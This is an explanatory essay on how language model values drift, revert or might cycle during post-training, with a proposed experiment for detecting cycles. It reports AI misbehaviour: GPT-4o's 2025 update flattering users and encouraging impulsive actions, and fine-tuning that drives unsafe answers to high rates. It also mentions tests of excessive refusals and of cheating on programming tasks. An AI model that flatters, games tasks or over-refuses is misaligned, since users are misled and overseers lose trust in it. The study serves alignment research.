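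Scores on tests of trustworthiness and sycophancy can rise or fall between successive models. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares 40 pairs of trust benchmark scores from adjacent generations of open chat models. The scores changed by 8 points on average, against roughly 2.2 points expected from sampling noise, and 47.5 per cent of the changes were declines. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score, which measures flattery and excessive agreement, rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The scores for Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 were not significantly different. A cycle would produce this pattern, but so would one mistake that the developer later corrected.

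A product can also keep its name when its model changes. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the balance of good and bad behaviour reversed between tests of GPT-5 through the same programming interface in mid-August and early October 2025. The provider may have started using new weights under the same name, but two measurements aren't enough to determine why the behaviour changed.

### Averaging the checkpoints

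A developer could try to remove the dependence on stopping time by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. On a circular path, this works only if the checkpoints cover whole turns. Averaging over the last quarter turn leaves the model 90 per cent as far from the centre as before, and over half a turn, 64 per cent as far.

Even averaging the weights over a full turn helps only if behaviour is roughly linear in the weights along the path, as it may be for a small orbit. Otherwise, averaging can fail badly. In the two-layer network, every checkpoint gives the same outputs, but each layer's weights average to zero over a full turn, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

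*Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) reports that, for a model trained with SimPO, the best weighted average of checkpoints beat the final checkpoint by about 1 per cent on a combined measure of truthfulness and toxicity. SimPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It minimises a single fixed loss, so the gain probably came from smoothing out noise or from picking the best of several averages. The best averages gave more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss, but in a game, a low loss may only mean that the opponent is weak at that moment.

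When averaging works, the result depends less on when training stops. But averaging doesn't make the disposition durable, and the centre of the orbit may not be what the developer wanted. In the example with risky plans, the centre is a model that picks its response at random.

### How values move during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and then during training on preferences. They used Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked each saved version 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each response was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

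SFT moved these stances quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral response on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9 per cent of the steps. Training on another dataset, Alpaca, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on standard preference data changes values little. The chosen and rejected responses in such data mostly express similar values, so training does little to favour one set of values over another. But not all the changes they measured were small. For example, SimPO raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27.

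When one response in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it, the choice of algorithm mattered much more. On immigration, training towards support raised the probability of support by 0.53 with direct preference optimisation and 0.15 with SimPO. That probability did not change with proximal policy optimisation, which used a frozen reward model and a KL penalty, though weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

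The study's two summary measures could miss a cycle. Drift magnitude compares only the start and end of a stage, so a full swing and return would count as zero. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level, so a stance could peak early and then swing back without affecting it. The published curves show the steps in between, and they look stable after SFT. Theory predicts this, because every method in the study trained one model on a fixed objective. The movements the study recorded are drift towards the values in the data.

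Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) found the same pattern in much larger models. Researchers applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the results closely matched the finished models on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating at programming tasks. They caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. If it does, the later stages of training, where developers would be more likely to set learners against each other, have so far left little room for values to cycle. However, comparing only the final models could miss values that shifted during those stages and then returned to where they started.

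Finer-grained habits are less steady. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks quirks that the open model Tülu 3 picked up during SFT. In the two later training stages, some grew and others shrank with no clear pattern, but they generally persisted. Three checkpoints per model are too few to distinguish a cycle from drift.

### How easily later training undoes safety

Dispositions that have settled can still be fragile. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B until neither gave unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca for only 25 updates. The rate of unsafe answers rose to 85.7 per cent for one version and 59.6 per cent for the other.

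Safety was just as easy to restore. Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Starting each response with an apology cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one version and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the other. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognition to refusal. Copying the safe model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model recovered 97 per cent of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones.

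The fine-tuning was fairly harsh and damaged more than safety. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 14 to 16 points in the same models. Training small adapters instead of all the weights kept the unsafe rate at 24.5 and 11.0 per cent.

Safety fell and then recovered because the researchers switched the training data, and each stage of training used a single loss. The changes are therefore due to forgetting and relearning, although they would look like part of a cycle on a plot.

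Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of such reversals. Their alignment score is the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, such as a safe one. They split each change in this score during SFT into a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers, and a driving force, which depends on the training data. In the simplest version, aligned and other answers use different words, and training on one word doesn't affect the others. The change in the score is then proportional to

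q(1 − q) · (rebound + drive),

where

rebound = −q Σaᵢ² + (1 − q) Σbᵢ² and drive = Σpᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

Here q is the chance that the answer will be aligned, aᵢ is the probability of next word i among aligned answers, bᵢ is its probability among unaligned answers, and pᵢ is its frequency in the training data. The sum Σaᵢ² is large when the next word in aligned answers is nearly always one of the same few words.

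Suppose 90 per cent of answers are safe and all of them start with the same word, while unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten other words. The rebound force is then −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the safe answers were also spread evenly over ten words, the force would be only −0.08. Training on unrelated data has little driving force, so the theory predicts that such training will erode a uniform style of refusal much faster than a varied one.

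When the model trains on unfiltered samples of its own answers, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force and the score stays the same on average, so the rebound force, despite its name, does not act on its own like a spring. Both forces come from one supervised loss, so they are not the potential and rotational parts of a game. They can push safety up or down but can't make training circle.

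Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B to answer safely, then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models reverted just as readily when trained on harmless answers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises an earlier theory that treats alignment as a stretched spring and predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster.

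Models trained on more uniform refusals also lost their safety faster, as the theory predicts. In a third stage, the researchers took models whose scores had fallen back to about the same level and retrained them on the original data. Those with more training in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ in how easily training can bring back an old disposition. These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly, because the forces are too complex to measure in a large model. The main theorem also covers only SFT with limited data.

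Liu, Xu and colleagues found a related effect of training history. They fine-tuned models on the opposing party's answers and measured how many of each model's matching answers switched sides. The table groups the models by what happened to their political preference after the first stage of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Answers that switched, Qwen3-8B | Answers that switched, OLMo-2-7B |
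|---|---|---|
| Clear, and later stages kept it | 20% | 26% |
| Neutral | 34% | 37% |
| Clear, but later stages changed it | 55% | 64% |

Preferences that had replaced earlier ones were the easiest to change. In many of these cases, the new data favoured the model's original preference, so this may be the same fast relearning. If it also happens within a single training run, a model that has just moved away from its old values could be easy to train back to them.

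The ranking was different when the researchers only prompted the model to ignore its instructions and give the opposing answer. OLMo models with a neutral first stage switched 38 per cent of their answers, while those with a clear first preference switched only 6 or 7 per cent. Durability therefore has to be measured against a particular kind of pressure.

### The 2025 sycophancy reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

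OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This is not evidence of cycling. The behaviour changed because the developers changed the objective, and it changed back because they reinstated saved weights, not because of further training. The shift may have built up over more than one release, since Fortune quotes chief executive Sam Altman blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates".

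The episode does show that versions with similar test results can have different dispositions. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy.

Developers could still create a slower cycle across successive models if users' ratings of one model shape the rewards for the next, which then draws different complaints. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, that existing models write some of the example responses, and that the April update used ratings from users. One model can therefore influence the next even if developers start again from the pre-trained weights.

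ChatGPT's tone later followed a somewhat similar pattern. After users complained that GPT-5 was too cold, OpenAI made it warmer and reported no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes a further move towards a conversational tone in November 2025. In March 2026, again in response to users, OpenAI announced fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026).

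However, these releases changed different traits. Warmth, flattery and caveats can change independently, and OpenAI's tests suggest that warmth returned without the flattery. To establish a cycle, someone would have to measure the same traits in every version and find that they returned to earlier levels more than once.

### An experiment to detect cycling values

Researchers could look for cycling values in a model small enough to train many times. The experiment would have five steps:

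1. Train the model with the method under study, such as debate or self-play on preferences, for about ten times the usual length. Keep the learning rate constant and save at least 100 evenly spaced checkpoints of every learner.
2. Ask every checkpoint the same value-laden questions, such as the 550 used by Bhatia and colleagues, and record its average stance on each topic.
3. Measure the difference in stances between every pair of checkpoints, and plot the average difference against the number of steps between them.
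4. Repeat the run with several seeds.
5. Repeat it again with every opponent and reward model frozen, so that only one learner remains.

If the values settle, the differences between late checkpoints stay at the noise level, however far apart the checkpoints are. If the values drift, the differences keep growing as the checkpoints get farther apart. If they cycle, the differences rise and then return to the noise level each time the gap between checkpoints reaches a whole number of periods. The cycle should disappear when only one learner remains, but drift and forgetting may continue.

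The researchers should analyse these differences directly instead of plotting the checkpoints along the two directions in which they vary most. Such plots are common, but a random walk in many dimensions also traces smooth, wave-like curves on them. The researchers should also plot each run separately before averaging the plots, so that cycles with different timing don't cancel out.

Asking each of 550 questions five times would give a sampling error of at most about 1 percentage point for an overall rate, so a swing of 10 points would be easy to see. But the same model can change its answers when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases, and points out that earlier drift studies don't state the smallest change they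 could detect. Differences between training runs can add more noise than sampling does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance.

The experiment also needs a planted cycle to check that the measurements can detect one. Researchers could train another copy of the model with an artificial judge that has the cyclic preferences from the risky plans example, and a KL penalty weak enough for the cycle to last. If they couldn't detect this known cycle, failing to find one in the real method would be little evidence that none exists. If they detected the planted cycle but no other, they could rule out cycles of similar size in the real method with periods up to about half the length of the run.

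For methods with a separate opponent, swapping opponents would give the strongest evidence on whether the rotation comes from the game. In the xy game, the player at x = 0 moves left if the opponent's y is positive and right if it is negative. Researchers could look for two checkpoints where the model has nearly the same stances but is moving in opposite directions, then swap their opponents, reset the optimiser to clear its momentum, and resume training. If the rotation comes from the game, each model should now move in the direction the other had been moving.
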